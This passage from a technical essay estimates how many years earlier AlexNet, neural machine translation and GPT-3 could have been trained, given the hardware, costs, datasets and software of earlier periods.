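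Convolutional networks took longer because it is hard to slide a filter over a picture efficiently on a GPU. According to Alex Krizhevsky's web page, his first convolutional network for the GTX 280 had a single layer of filters and accepted only pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. He reports that it ran about 140 times faster than a plain program on an Intel processor, but adds that the gap would shrink if Intel wrote a good routine. He then wrote more general routines, which he last updated in May 2010. His later program for the GTX 580 generation, cuda-convnet, does the central calculation several times faster than those routines.

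The table's estimate for 2008, two or three weeks on a pair of C1060s, assumes code as good as that of 2012. With Krizhevsky's 2010 routines, the same cards might have needed two months. The 2012 code was written for a newer type of chip and would not have run on them without changes, so someone in 2008 with the AlexNet paper would still have had to write fast routines for the older design.

Very few people could do that. Cireşan and colleagues call tuning CUDA code by hand "very time-consuming and error prone". They avoided much of it because the 2010 cards had a new shared cache, a small, fast memory that the chip manages automatically. On older cards, the programmer had to decide where to keep each piece of data. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* mentions two other GPU versions, by Rafael Uetz and Sven Behnke in 2009 and by Daniel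 Strigl and colleagues in 2010. Cireşan's team found them inflexible because their designers had either fixed the network to suit the chip or relied on general-purpose libraries. So CUDA made AlexNet possible in principle from 2007, but the 2010 cards made it much easier to program.

### A near miss in Switzerland

Cireşan worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the IDSIA laboratory in Switzerland. By February 2011 the group had a fast, flexible convolutional network running on GPUs, which Schmidhuber calls DanNet. It had the same basic parts as AlexNet. The team started from random parameters and trained it on labelled examples, without first training it on unlabelled data, a step many researchers then thought deep networks needed.

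Its results on standard tests were good but undramatic. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, the best network had an error rate of 19.5%, down from the previous record of 20.4%. It did better in contests, and by Schmidhuber's account won four in a row, on Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in March 2012 and the detection of dividing cells in September 2012. (Hsu puts all four in 2011.) In the traffic-sign contest it misread 0.56% of the signs, while human testers misread 1.16% on average and the next best program 1.69%.

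The team's computer had two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s, with a combined peak speed of about 5.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, nearly twice that of AlexNet's two GPUs. ImageNet was public, and anyone could enter the 2011 contest. So a group that believed in deep networks had working code, enough computing power and access to the images more than a year before AlexNet won.

The DanNet team would still have had to adapt its method. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, whereas AlexNet trained on 24 times as many pictures with 49 times as many pixels each. The DanNet paper describes no way to spread one network over several cards, and a GTX 480 has only half the memory of AlexNet's cards. But the single-card version of AlexNet shows that a smaller network could have lost some accuracy and still won. The leading programs improved so little in the 2011 contest that a DanNet with an error of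 22% would have beaten them clearly. Whether DanNet could have reached 22% depends on how much of AlexNet's accuracy came from techniques that DanNet did not use.

### Which of the tricks were new

AlexNet's overall design was old. According to Understanding AI, it differed little, except in size, from the networks that Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. Before 2012, researchers might have lacked the techniques to train a network that large.

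Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most important of them. The usual non-linear function in a unit was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing a parameter barely affects the output, so learning slows down. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so it never flattens on the positive side. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh.

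This is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the factor of six held for AlexNet, a tanh version would have taken about a month to train on the GTX 580s and about three months on the cards of 2008. That is slow but not hopeless for a single run, and DanNet won its contests with tanh. However, Krizhevsky and his colleagues say they could not have experimented with networks of this size using the older units. A researcher in 2008 could have tried the ReLU in an afternoon. Schmidhuber traces it to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969, and Vinod Nair and Hinton recommended it in 2010.

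Dropout was the newest ingredient. Hinton's group introduced it in 2012. For each training picture, the program switches off each unit in two of the final layers with a probability of one half. No unit can then rely on particular other units, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the examples. Dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Krizhevsky and colleagues report substantial overfitting without it but don't give the error rate, which is the most important number for estimating how much earlier AlexNet could have been trained.

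Data augmentation also reduces overfitting. The program cut random patches of 224 × 224 pixels out of each 256 × 256 picture and mirrored half of them, giving up to 2,048 variants per picture. The CPU prepared these while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so this added no training time. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that without the variants they would have had to use a much smaller network. Distorting training pictures was already standard practice, and Simard, Steinkraus and John Platt had done it for handwriting in 2003.

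The paper does give numbers for several smaller techniques. The network had a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 test pictures. Leaving out a step that balances the strengths of neighbouring filters raises the error by 1.2 points, and undoing a change in how the network shrinks its intermediate pictures adds 0.3. Using a smaller network on a single card adds 1.2, and judging each test picture from one view instead of ten adds 1.3. If these increases simply add up, a network without any of the four techniques would have an error of 21%, still almost five points better than the best rival's 25.7%. That margin leaves room for the combined increase to be somewhat larger than the sum.

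The small refinements were not decisive and the old techniques were available to anyone, so the remaining question is whether a team would have needed dropout. Schmidhuber argues that winning vision contests required neither ReLUs nor dropout, and that the only important task at the time was to speed up known methods with GPUs. He has an interest in this conclusion because his group's network used neither, and the group's contests involved smaller collections of pictures. But AlexNet's design gives another reason to think that a team could have managed without dropout. In a version that Dive into Deep Learning analyses, the three final layers hold 92% of the parameters and do only 5% of the arithmetic, so much of the capacity to memorise is in layers that a designer could shrink. Krizhevsky and colleagues also found that removing a single filter layer, with at most 1% of the parameters, made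 the results worse, which suggests that the accuracy came largely from depth rather than the number of parameters. A network with small final layers and no dropout would probably have been worse than AlexNet but better than its rivals, though the AlexNet paper doesn't include a test of one.

### A date for each counterfactual

In the full-recipe counterfactual, a university laboratory has the AlexNet paper and a few thousand dollars. Using ImageNet as it really existed, the laboratory could have trained the network in the second half of 2009, three years early. If it also knew to collect its own photographs, it could have done so in late 2008, when cards with enough memory had just come out. Late 2007 might have been possible with CUDA and the Tesla C870, but only with four or more cards and very good programming. A government laboratory could have used a supercomputer as soon as it had the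 pictures, perhaps at the end of 2006. The delay is therefore three to four years for an ordinary laboratory and up to six for a state, though the six-year figure depends on a guess about how quickly anyone could have gathered the data.

In the known-to-work counterfactual, the researchers know only that a large convolutional network trained on a million labelled photographs beats everything else. They would have had good reason to start labelling in 2007 and to write GPU code as soon as CUDA appeared, but they would still have had to work out the details. Hsu reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet. At five or six days per run, his one computer could complete at most about 70 full runs in that year. A pair of 2008 cards could have completed about 25 with equally good code. The researchers could have bought three such pairs for about $10,000, so the slower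 cards need not have delayed them for long. The best estimate is 2009 to 2011, one to three years before the real date.

More money alone would have made the least difference. In 2011 IDSIA already had more graphics cards than AlexNet needed, and a larger budget would not have given its researchers the idea of trying ImageNet. Computing was also cheap enough in Toronto that the project began when Ilya Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to do it, in 2011. On this evidence, a richer field with the same knowledge would have produced AlexNet in 2011 or 2012, a year early at most. Li is the only person involved whom more money would clearly have helped. Her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" while it paid for the labels, and with a bigger grant she might have released ImageNet some months sooner.

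## How much earlier could neural translation have worked?

AlexNet was an enlarged version of a design from the 1990s, and neural translation seems to have a similar history. Two groups in Spain published neural translators in 1997, seventeen years before Sutskever and colleagues used one to beat a phrase-based system. Whether that gap was a delay depends on how similar the early designs were to the later ones and how much the later ones would have cost to run in 1997.

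### How the networks translate

Researchers call the 2014 design an encoder–decoder. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, explains it with the sentence "My flight is delayed." The encoder starts with a list of numbers that stands for an empty sentence. It combines this list with the numbers for "my" to get a list that represents "My", then combines that with the numbers for "flight" to represent "My flight", and continues until one list represents the whole sentence.

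The decoder then calculates a probability for every word in its Spanish vocabulary, and if training has gone well, "Mi" gets the highest. It combines its current state with "Mi", calculates new probabilities and picks "vuelo". It stops when the most likely next item is a marker for the end of the sentence. Training adjusts both networks together to make the human translation of each sentence more probable.

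The weak point is the single list of numbers between the two networks, which is as long for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck with a method called attention. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate list h_j for each source word j. Before the decoder writes word i, a small extra network compares the decoder's state with each h_j and gives it a score e_ij. The program turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the lists:

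α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij × h_j

The decoder bases each output word i on its own summary of the source sentence, c_i. When it translates "the man" into French, for example, it can take "man" into account before choosing between "le", "la" and "l'".

After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the network scored 26.8 BLEU with attention and 17.8 without. Longer training raised the score with attention to 28.5, but a phrase-based system scored 33.3. Much of the shortfall came from the network's vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences with no words outside that vocabulary, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

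Instead of attention, Sutskever and colleagues used a bigger network and reversed the English sentences. They had to combine two networks to match the phrase-based system, and they combined five to beat it.

### The translators of 1997

In *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, Castano and Casacuberta (1997) trained a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back into itself at every step, to translate sentences about shapes. One such sentence describes a medium light square that touches a circle, and each language has a vocabulary of about 30 words. A companion paper by Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, gives the details.

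In the harder version of the task, some sentences also describe adding or removing a shape. The network had 140 hidden units and 80,360 connections. After training on 3,000 sentence pairs, it translated 98.4% of 6,000 new Spanish sentences into English without a mistake. The best competing program, which used a more conventional method, translated 48.7% correctly after training on the same examples. But the competing programs trained in minutes, while the networks took "days and even weeks".

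This network began translating while the source sentence was still coming in, and its input at each step was a window of 14 source words, so it was not an encoder–decoder. *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) came closer to that design. Forcada and Ñeco's program built a representation of the complete input and then unfolded it into the output, though they claimed success only on "simple translation tasks". Forcada calls the similarity to the encoder–decoder coincidental. Ñeco also worked on translations whose input and output differ in length, and recognised that the network would have to learn how the two line up, a problem that attention later solved for real languages.

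Forcada and Ñeco's 1997 design therefore fits Koehn's comparison to modern systems better than Castaño and Casacuberta's does, though he applies it to both. Koehn blames weak computers for the almost two decades of neglect that followed. Casacuberta's own explanation is broader. In *Traducción automática neuronal*, Casacuberta Nolla and Peris Abril (2017) call the early work very promising and credit its eventual success to new network designs and components as well as new processors.

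### The 2014 run on older computers

Koehn's claim about computing is easy to check, because Sutskever and colleagues describe their networks in detail. Each one has 384 million parameters, but 240 million of these are in tables of word representations, where the program only looks up the row for the current word. An English word takes a calculation with the encoder's other 32 million parameters. A French word takes 32 million in the decoder and 80 million more to give each of the 80,000 words in the vocabulary a probability. Training costs about six FLOP per parameter used, and the program went through 304 million English words and 348 million French words 7.5 times. The training compute for one network is therefore

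(304 million × 32 million + 348 million × 112 million) × 6 × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

This is almost five times as much as AlexNet took. All five networks together took about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

Eight GPUs trained one network in about ten days. A single GPU would have needed only 33 days, because it processed 1,700 words per second and the eight together processed 6,300. Four of the GPUs each held one layer of the LSTMs, and the other four split the computation for choosing among the 80,000 words.

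Castaño and colleagues report that training took "days and even weeks", which gives a rough idea of how fast a researcher's computer was in 1997. One of their smaller networks needed 1,000 to 3,000 passes through its examples. If their largest network needed as many passes and sentences had about 15 words each, its training took 2 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^13 FLOP. A computer that achieved 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s would have finished in 5 to 15 days, which is consistent with the reported times.

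The table shows how long one of the 2014 networks would have taken to train on older machines. We assume that the supercomputers run at their full rated speed. We also assume that the older graphics cards reach 31% of their peak speed, as AlexNet's did, and lose as much speed from sharing the work as the eight GPUs did in 2014.

| Computer | Year | Time to train one network |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's workstation | 1997 | 1,400 years |
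| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of its day | 1997 | 25 days |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | 2 hours |
| Eight Tesla C1060 cards (about $13,600) | 2008 | 5 weeks |
| Eight GTX 580 cards with 3 GB (about $5,000) | 2011 | 2 weeks |
| The eight GPUs that Sutskever and colleagues used | 2014 | 10 days |

Koehn is clearly right about university laboratories in 1997. ASCI Red, at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could have done the arithmetic, but spreading an LSTM over its thousands of processors would have been very hard. By 2008 the necessary hardware cost less than a car. The five-week figure may be optimistic, since an LSTM might not use an old card as efficiently as AlexNet would have, but even ten weeks would have been bearable.

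A university could have had enough text in 2009, a year after it could have bought the hardware. Sutskever and colleagues trained on 12 million sentence pairs. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the full English–French collection for the 2014 shared task had 850 million words, about half of them from United Nations documents and 61 million from the European Parliament. Koehn had published an earlier version of the parliamentary collection by 2005, and the organisers of the shared task added a very large collection of French and English web pages in 2009.

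Google launched its translation service in 2006 and probably had enough text by then, because it had been copying the web for years. It would have had to train the network on ordinary processors, because CUDA did not come out until 2007. A thousand processors that each achieved a billion FLOP/s could have trained one network in 25 days if they lost no time exchanging results. They would have lost a lot, and nobody in 2006 had much experience training one network on so many machines.

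### How much text a neural translator needs

These dates assume that a neural translator needs hundreds of millions of words. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested this by training neural and phrase-based systems on English–Spanish collections of 0.4 million to 386 million words. On the smallest collection, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. That neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination.

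The neural system improved much faster as the collection grew, and overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words. It needed more than 100 million to overtake a stronger phrase-based system that was also trained on two billion words of Spanish text. Even 15 million words is far more than the 3,000 sentence pairs used in 1997. But by 1993, researchers at IBM had already trained a statistical translator on 1.8 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament, probably more than 15 million words. So a large enough collection existed for at least one language pair before Castaño and Casacuberta built their network.

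Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, then reversed much of the result on small collections. They suspected that neural systems had lost because researchers had trained them with settings meant for large collections. To test this, they trained systems to translate TED talks from German into English, changing the settings step by step. The table gives BLEU scores for their smallest and largest collections.

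| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, with settings close to Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + dropout, a deeper network and other general improvements | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + a smaller vocabulary | 12.1 | not tested |
| + fewer words per training step | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

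The fully tuned neural system beat the phrase-based one at every training-set size tested. On a Korean–English collection of about 90,000 sentence pairs, a neural system with the same settings scored 10.4, against 6.6 for the phrase-based system and 2.9 for the untuned neural one. The smaller vocabulary helps because the program splits rare words into fragments, which appear in enough different words for the network to learn something about them.

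Suppose a group in 2007 had trained a neural translator on three million words with ordinary settings. It would have lost narrowly to the phrase-based system, and the group could reasonably have concluded that it needed more data. That much text was enough to win by six points, but the group would not have known how to use it. Some of the missing knowledge was which values to choose for settings that every such program has. The rest did not exist yet. Dropout dates from 2012, and most of the other general improvements in the table reached translation between 2016 and 2018.

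Better methods also reduce the computing needed. The settings that Sennrich and Zhang list imply roughly 10^15 FLOP for each pass through the 3.2 million words. If training takes 20 passes, which is a guess, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP, about a hundredth of what one of the 2014 networks took. One Tesla C870 card from 2007 could have done this in two days at AlexNet's efficiency. The 1997 workstation would have needed almost 13 years.

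But a win on a small collection would not have displaced phrase-based translation. Sennrich and Zhang trained both systems on the same text, while a neural system in 2007 would have had to compete with phrase-based systems trained on far more. Sennrich and Zhang also tested on talks that resembled the training talks, and neural systems do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Koehn and Knowles trained both types on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. Most of the early collections came from parliaments, so a neural system trained on them might have done badly on news or web pages. Still, a six-point win with the same training text would have given researchers a strong reason to continue.

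### From 2013 to Google's product

Neural networks entered translation gradually. *From Feature to Paradigm* dates their use inside statistical systems to 2006, when researchers had a network rescore the candidate translations that a statistical system proposed. Koehn reports large improvements in public evaluations, but says that other groups were slow to follow because of the computing involved. Many had no GPUs, or nobody who knew how to use them. As late as 2009, Castaño was still working on how the 1997 translator should represent words.

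Three groups then built complete neural translators within about a year. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom published theirs in 2013. They were the first to turn a whole source sentence into a single list of numbers, according to Sutskever and colleagues, whose paper followed in 2014. In Montreal, Kyunghyun Cho and others published an encoder–decoder in 2014, at first as an addition to a phrase-based system, and Bahdanau joined Cho and Yoshua Bengio to add attention that September. The timing suggests that something all three groups needed had only recently become available, though these were not three independent discoveries. The groups read one another's work, and Sutskever and colleagues acknowledge that their approach was closely related to the other two.

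Money was not an obvious obstacle by then. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their best network on one GPU in ten and a half days. They wrote it with Theano, a free program released around 2010 that turns mathematical formulas into GPU code, so they did not have to write fast routines by hand as Krizhevsky had. Sutskever and colleagues used few recent techniques. They trained LSTMs, which date from 1997, with the simplest standard procedure, limiting the size of each correction. They used no dropout and described the networks as fairly easy to train.

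A product that millions of people could use took two more years and much more computing. Wu and colleagues describe what Google had to add:

- **Depth.** The encoder and decoder each have eight layers, twice as many as in 2014. Ordinary stacks of LSTMs worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. Google fixed this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that the training signal can pass through more easily.
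- **Rare words.** The program breaks words into pieces from a list of 8,000 to 32,000, so it can write names and other words that are not in any fixed vocabulary.
- **Training hardware.** One copy of the network occupied eight GPUs, and Google usually trained around ten copies at once that shared their parameters.
- **Speed in use.** A server with 88 processor cores took 22 minutes to translate 6,003 test sentences. With Google's own chip for neural networks, the TPU, it took just over six minutes.

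Casacuberta Nolla and Peris Abril, citing Google, report that machine translation produces more than 100 billion words a day. If sentences average about 25 words, a service of that size would need roughly 10,000 ordinary servers, or 3,000 with TPUs. Researchers could have built an experimental neural translator years earlier, but a free public service would have been extremely expensive.

### Three ranges of dates

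The following delays count back from 2014. Anyone who dates the breakthrough to the clear victories of 2016 should add two years.

With the full recipe of 2014, a university laboratory could have repeated the result in 2009, five years early. Training the two networks needed to match the phrase-based system would have taken about ten weeks on 2008 graphics cards, and training all five would have taken six months. Adding attention, word pieces and Sennrich and Zhang's settings to the recipe could have let a laboratory in 2007, seven years early, beat a phrase-based system trained on the same few million words. Google could perhaps have achieved the 2014 result between 2006 and 2008. A government with BlueGene/L could have done it in 2005, and a much smaller system might have been possible on ASCI Red in 1997, though only with remarkable programming.

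In the known-to-work counterfactual, researchers know only that a large recurrent network trained on millions of translated sentences beats the phrase-based method. They would have known about LSTMs and could have started writing GPU code in 2007, but they would still have had to discover attention or the trick of reversing the source sentence. One machine with eight 2008 GPUs could have finished only about ten full-size training runs a year. Smaller runs would have been quicker but misleading, because a neural translator with the wrong settings looks hopeless when trained on a small collection of sentences. Neural translation would most likely have worked between 2010 and 2012, two to four years early.

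A larger budget alone would probably have brought the result forward by a year at most, to 2013. The groups that Koehn says had no GPUs might have bought them, and some of those groups might have moved from rescoring to complete neural translators a little sooner. But until 2013 most translation researchers would have spent extra money on their existing phrase-based systems, which improved reliably with more text.

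## How much earlier could GPT-3 have been trained?

Graphics cards that an ordinary laboratory could afford would have been enough to build AlexNet and the first good neural translators years early. GPT-3 is a harder case because it is so much larger. Brown and colleagues count six FLOP for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. Its training compute was therefore

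6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took about 140,000 times as much computation as training one of the 2014 translation networks. At this scale, how early it could have been trained depends mainly on how much money a team could spend and how many chips it could make work together.

### The fastest computer of 2005

Dynomight's estimate that BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days assumes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That was the machine's speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. BlueGene/L's theoretical peak was 3.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2006), a ranking of the world's fastest computers.

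Real programs ran more slowly than Linpack. NNSA (2006), the American nuclear weapons agency that owned the machine, announced a record of 2.07 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a scientific application, a materials simulation. At that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken 56 days. At 31% of the theoretical peak, the share AlexNet achieved on its graphics cards, it would have taken about 100 days. Some physics programs reached only a fifth of the peak, which would mean five months. All of these training times are practical, so using these speeds instead of Linpack's hardly changes the date.

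Dynomight's figure of 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 may also be too high. The largest of the four estimates behind it matches a figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which lists 2.52 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. But that model processed 300 billion tokens during training, probably far more than GPT-2 did.

BlueGene/L had enough memory, but using it would have been awkward. It had about 32 terabytes, according to TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*, split among 131,072 processor cores, or only about 250 MB per core. Adam, the training method used for GPT-3, stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its latest correction and two running averages. For GPT-2 these take up 24 GB, so a single copy of the network would have filled the memory of about a hundred cores.

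GPT-3 was out of reach because it took more than 300 times as much compute as Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. Even after its owners enlarged it and doubled its speed, BlueGene/L would have needed about 18 years to train GPT-3 at its full Linpack speed, and perhaps twice that in practice. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) puts the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest computers at 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. All of them together would have needed more than four years, even with no time lost in connecting them.

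### AlexNet's graphics cards by the thousand

Epoch AI's simulation estimates that by 2012, 16 million GTX 580 cards could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three months. It calculates how long the cards would spend computing and how long they would spend moving data, then finds the largest training run that keeps them above 80% of the best speed they can sustain. At their full theoretical speed, the cards would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the simulated run achieves roughly half of that.

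Epoch AI labels several of the inputs as speculative. These include the assumption that a card can sustain 85% of its theoretical speed, and delays of 22.5 millionths of a second for each matrix multiplication and 5 millionths for each message between cards. The delays matter most in the largest runs, because as more cards share a calculation, each card's part gets shorter but the delay stays the same. In the simulated run, 512 cards split the arithmetic of a single layer. GPT-3 needs about 1/300 of that run's compute, so a team could divide the work less finely, and the estimate for GPT-3 depends less on these guesses.

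To train GPT-3 on the same cards in 90 days, assume that they reach 40% of their theoretical speed:

1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per card

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (4.9 × 10^18) ≈ 64,000 cards.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $300 per card, for a total of $19 million. That price looks low for 2012. At $628, the only surviving price for the 3 GB version, the cards would have cost $40 million. At AlexNet's 31% efficiency, the team would have needed 82,000 cards, costing $25 million to $52 million.

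The cards would have been only part of the cost. The simulation assumes ideal conditions and leaves out electricity, breakdowns and whether anyone could have bought so many cards. A GTX 580 draws up to about 244 watts, so 64,000 of them would have used up to about 16 megawatts, eleven times as much as BlueGene/L. Three months of electricity would have cost perhaps $2 million or $3 million. At eight cards per computer, the project would also have needed about 8,000 computers. If each computer and its share of the network cost $5,000, which is a guess, that adds $40 million. The whole project would then have cost between $60 million and $110 million, or 12 to 22 times the $5 million that Jones estimates GPT-3's computing cost in 2020.

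Nvidia sold gaming cards by the million, so an order of 64,000 would have been large but possible. The full simulated run, with 16 million cards, is much less realistic. The cards would have used about 4 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors, and no manufacturer was ready to supply one customer with that many high-end cards.

The next table shows the same calculation for earlier cards and for two smaller models, again with the cards running at 40% of their theoretical speed for 90 days. The costs cover only the cards, at the prices given earlier for AlexNet.

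| Card | Year | GPT-2 | GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla C870 | 2007 | 930 cards, $1.4 million | 4,400 cards, $6.6 million | 292,000 cards, $440 million |
| Tesla C1060 | 2008 | 520 cards, $0.9 million | 2,500 cards, $4.2 million | 162,000 cards, $280 million |
| GTX 580 (3 GB) | 2011 | 200 cards, $130,000 | 970 cards, $0.6 million | 64,000 cards, $40 million |

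The middle column matters because one of GPT-3's best-known results was possible on a much smaller budget. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model on the same 300 billion tokens, and the version with 2.7 billion parameters took 1/66 of the full model's compute. Given a few examples, it did better on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, than Turing-NLG, the 17-billion-parameter model that held the record before GPT-3. About $4 million of cards could have produced that result in 2008. Other abilities needed the full size. Brown and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more from worked examples, so a small version would have looked less impressive as a general-purpose system.

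The largest supercomputers reached the necessary speed at about the same time as the gaming cards. Titan, in the United States, ran Linpack at 1.76 × 10^16 FLOP/s in late 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 reached 3.39 × 10^16 in mid-2013. At those speeds, training GPT-3 would have taken seven months on Titan and three and a half months on Tianhe-2. At half those speeds, it would have taken 14 months on Titan and seven on Tianhe-2.

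Linpack somewhat understates how fast these machines could train a neural network, because it uses 64-bit numbers. Training works well with less precise 32-bit numbers, which graphics chips process much faster. By Epoch AI's specifications, a GTX 580 is eight times faster with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. Titan also contained graphics chips, so a careful programmer might have shortened the training somewhat. Even so, a government would have had to devote its best computer to one experiment for most of a year.

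### Dividing one model among thousands of chips

A room full of graphics cards cannot train GPT-3 without software to divide the work. There are three main ways to do it, and Epoch AI's simulation combines them:

- **Data parallelism.** Several copies of the network each process different text, then average the corrections to their parameters.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** Different cards hold different layers, and pass their results along.
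- **Tensor parallelism.** Several cards share the arithmetic of a single layer.

Brown and colleagues used the second and third because their larger models would not fit in one chip's memory. The problem would have been worse on the cards of 2012. GPT-3 has 96 layers, with about 1.8 billion parameters in each. At four stored numbers per parameter, a single layer needs 29 GB, but eight 3 GB cards have only 24 GB. If each copy of the network stored all four numbers, even one layer would have had to be split across two computers, and by Epoch AI's figures, the connection between computers is eight times slower than the one inside them.

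The network would still probably have been fast enough. GPT-3 updated its parameters after every 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took about 94,000 updates. Spread over 90 days, that allows 83 seconds per update. A complete copy of the model needs at least 930 of the 3 GB cards, so 64,000 cards could hold up to 68 copies. After each update, every card would have to exchange about 0.75 GB of corrections for its share of the parameters. At 1 GB per second, this would take a few of the 83 seconds. The traffic within each copy is heavier and harder to estimate, and handling it would have taken most of the programming effort.

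The software would also have to handle breakdowns, because one failed card can stop the whole run in this kind of training. Suppose each card fails once in five years, an optimistic guess for gaming hardware running day and night. A cluster of 64,000 would then lose about 35 cards a day, or one every 41 minutes. The program would have to save its state often and switch to spare cards automatically. The GTX 580 also had no error-correcting memory, so some memory errors would have gone unnoticed.

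Programmers did not have this software in 2012, although they had made a start by splitting AlexNet across two cards. The eight-GPU translator of 2014 used simple forms of pipeline and tensor parallelism, and Google's translator of 2016 added data parallelism. Scaling from there to tens of thousands of cards would have been a large engineering project. GPT-3's list of contributions gives an idea of the staff required. It credits two people with an early version of the method for splitting the model, one with fast GPU routines, one with reducing the memory used in training, and six with making the clusters run well. The GPT-3 team also had newer chips and a fast network that Microsoft provided.

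Google knew how to spread language models over thousands of ordinary machines, but those models were much easier to divide than neural networks. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) describes one for which 500 machines prepared the training examples in about seven hours and 5,000 machines set the parameters in about an hour. It consisted of separate yes-or-no predictors, each trained independently. In a neural network, each layer depends on the results of the one before, so the cards have to exchange data constantly. Experience with the first kind of model would only partly have prepared Google for the second.

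### Finding enough text

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away, supplied 60% of the training mix. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text, collected between 2016 and 2019, and reduced it to 570 GB by removing near-duplicates and using a program to select pages that resembled good writing. They trained GPT-3 on less than half of that, about 250 GB.

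Google had more raw text than this by 2007. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained a model on up to two trillion tokens, almost seven times as many as GPT-3 read. It was an n-gram model, which counts how often short runs of words occur and uses the counts to predict the next word. Their simplified version, called Stupid Backoff, works roughly like this:

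score(word | previous words) = count(previous words + word) ÷ count(previous words)

If the run never occurs in the training text, the program drops its first word, tries again and multiplies the score by a fixed penalty. The finished model held 300 billion runs of words. A neural network could have trained on the same pages, so Google had enough text for GPT-3 at least five years before it could have bought the hardware for under $100 million. The pages would have needed cleaning, since Brown and colleagues found that lightly filtered web text was worse for training.

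Outsiders had to wait longer. Common Crawl says it was founded in 2007 and first copied the web in 2008. By July 2012 anyone could download about 6 billion documents, according to Stephens (2012). Common Crawl announced a new batch that month in *2012 Crawl Data Now Available* (2012). If a typical document contained 2.5 kilobytes of plain text, which is another guess, the total was 15 terabytes, and a team would have had to keep 1.7% of it to get 250 GB. GPT-3's filter kept about 1.3% of its data by size, but the input was measured compressed, so the true share was smaller. A 2012 team would therefore have had to accept worse pages or train on the good ones several times. Brown and colleagues repeated their best sources, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

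Dynomight's reader raised a doubt about 2005 as a date for GPT-2. Collecting as much text as OpenAI used would not have been the difficulty. Search engines already indexed billions of pages in 2005, and a program fetching ten pages a second would have collected the 8 million used for GPT-2 in nine days.

Choosing the pages would have been harder. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, up to December 2017. In effect, millions of people had sorted the web for free. Reddit only opened in mid-2005. A team at that time could have used newspaper archives, web directories or links saved on bookmarking sites, but the result would probably have been smaller or less varied.

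Language researchers at the time did not think of text as plentiful. Yuret (2006) called the scarcity of data a big problem, because English has around 10^15 possible three-word sequences and no collection contained enough examples of them. He tried using the number of hits that Google reported for a phrase instead. Google published its own counts from a trillion words in 2006, but counts of short phrases would have been no use for GPT-2, which learns from long continuous passages. This is good evidence of what text researchers had, but they may have been able to collect more if they had seen a reason to. A government laboratory with the full recipe could probably have gathered as much text as GPT-2 used in 2005 or 2006, though of somewhat lower quality.

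### GPT-2 for less than $100

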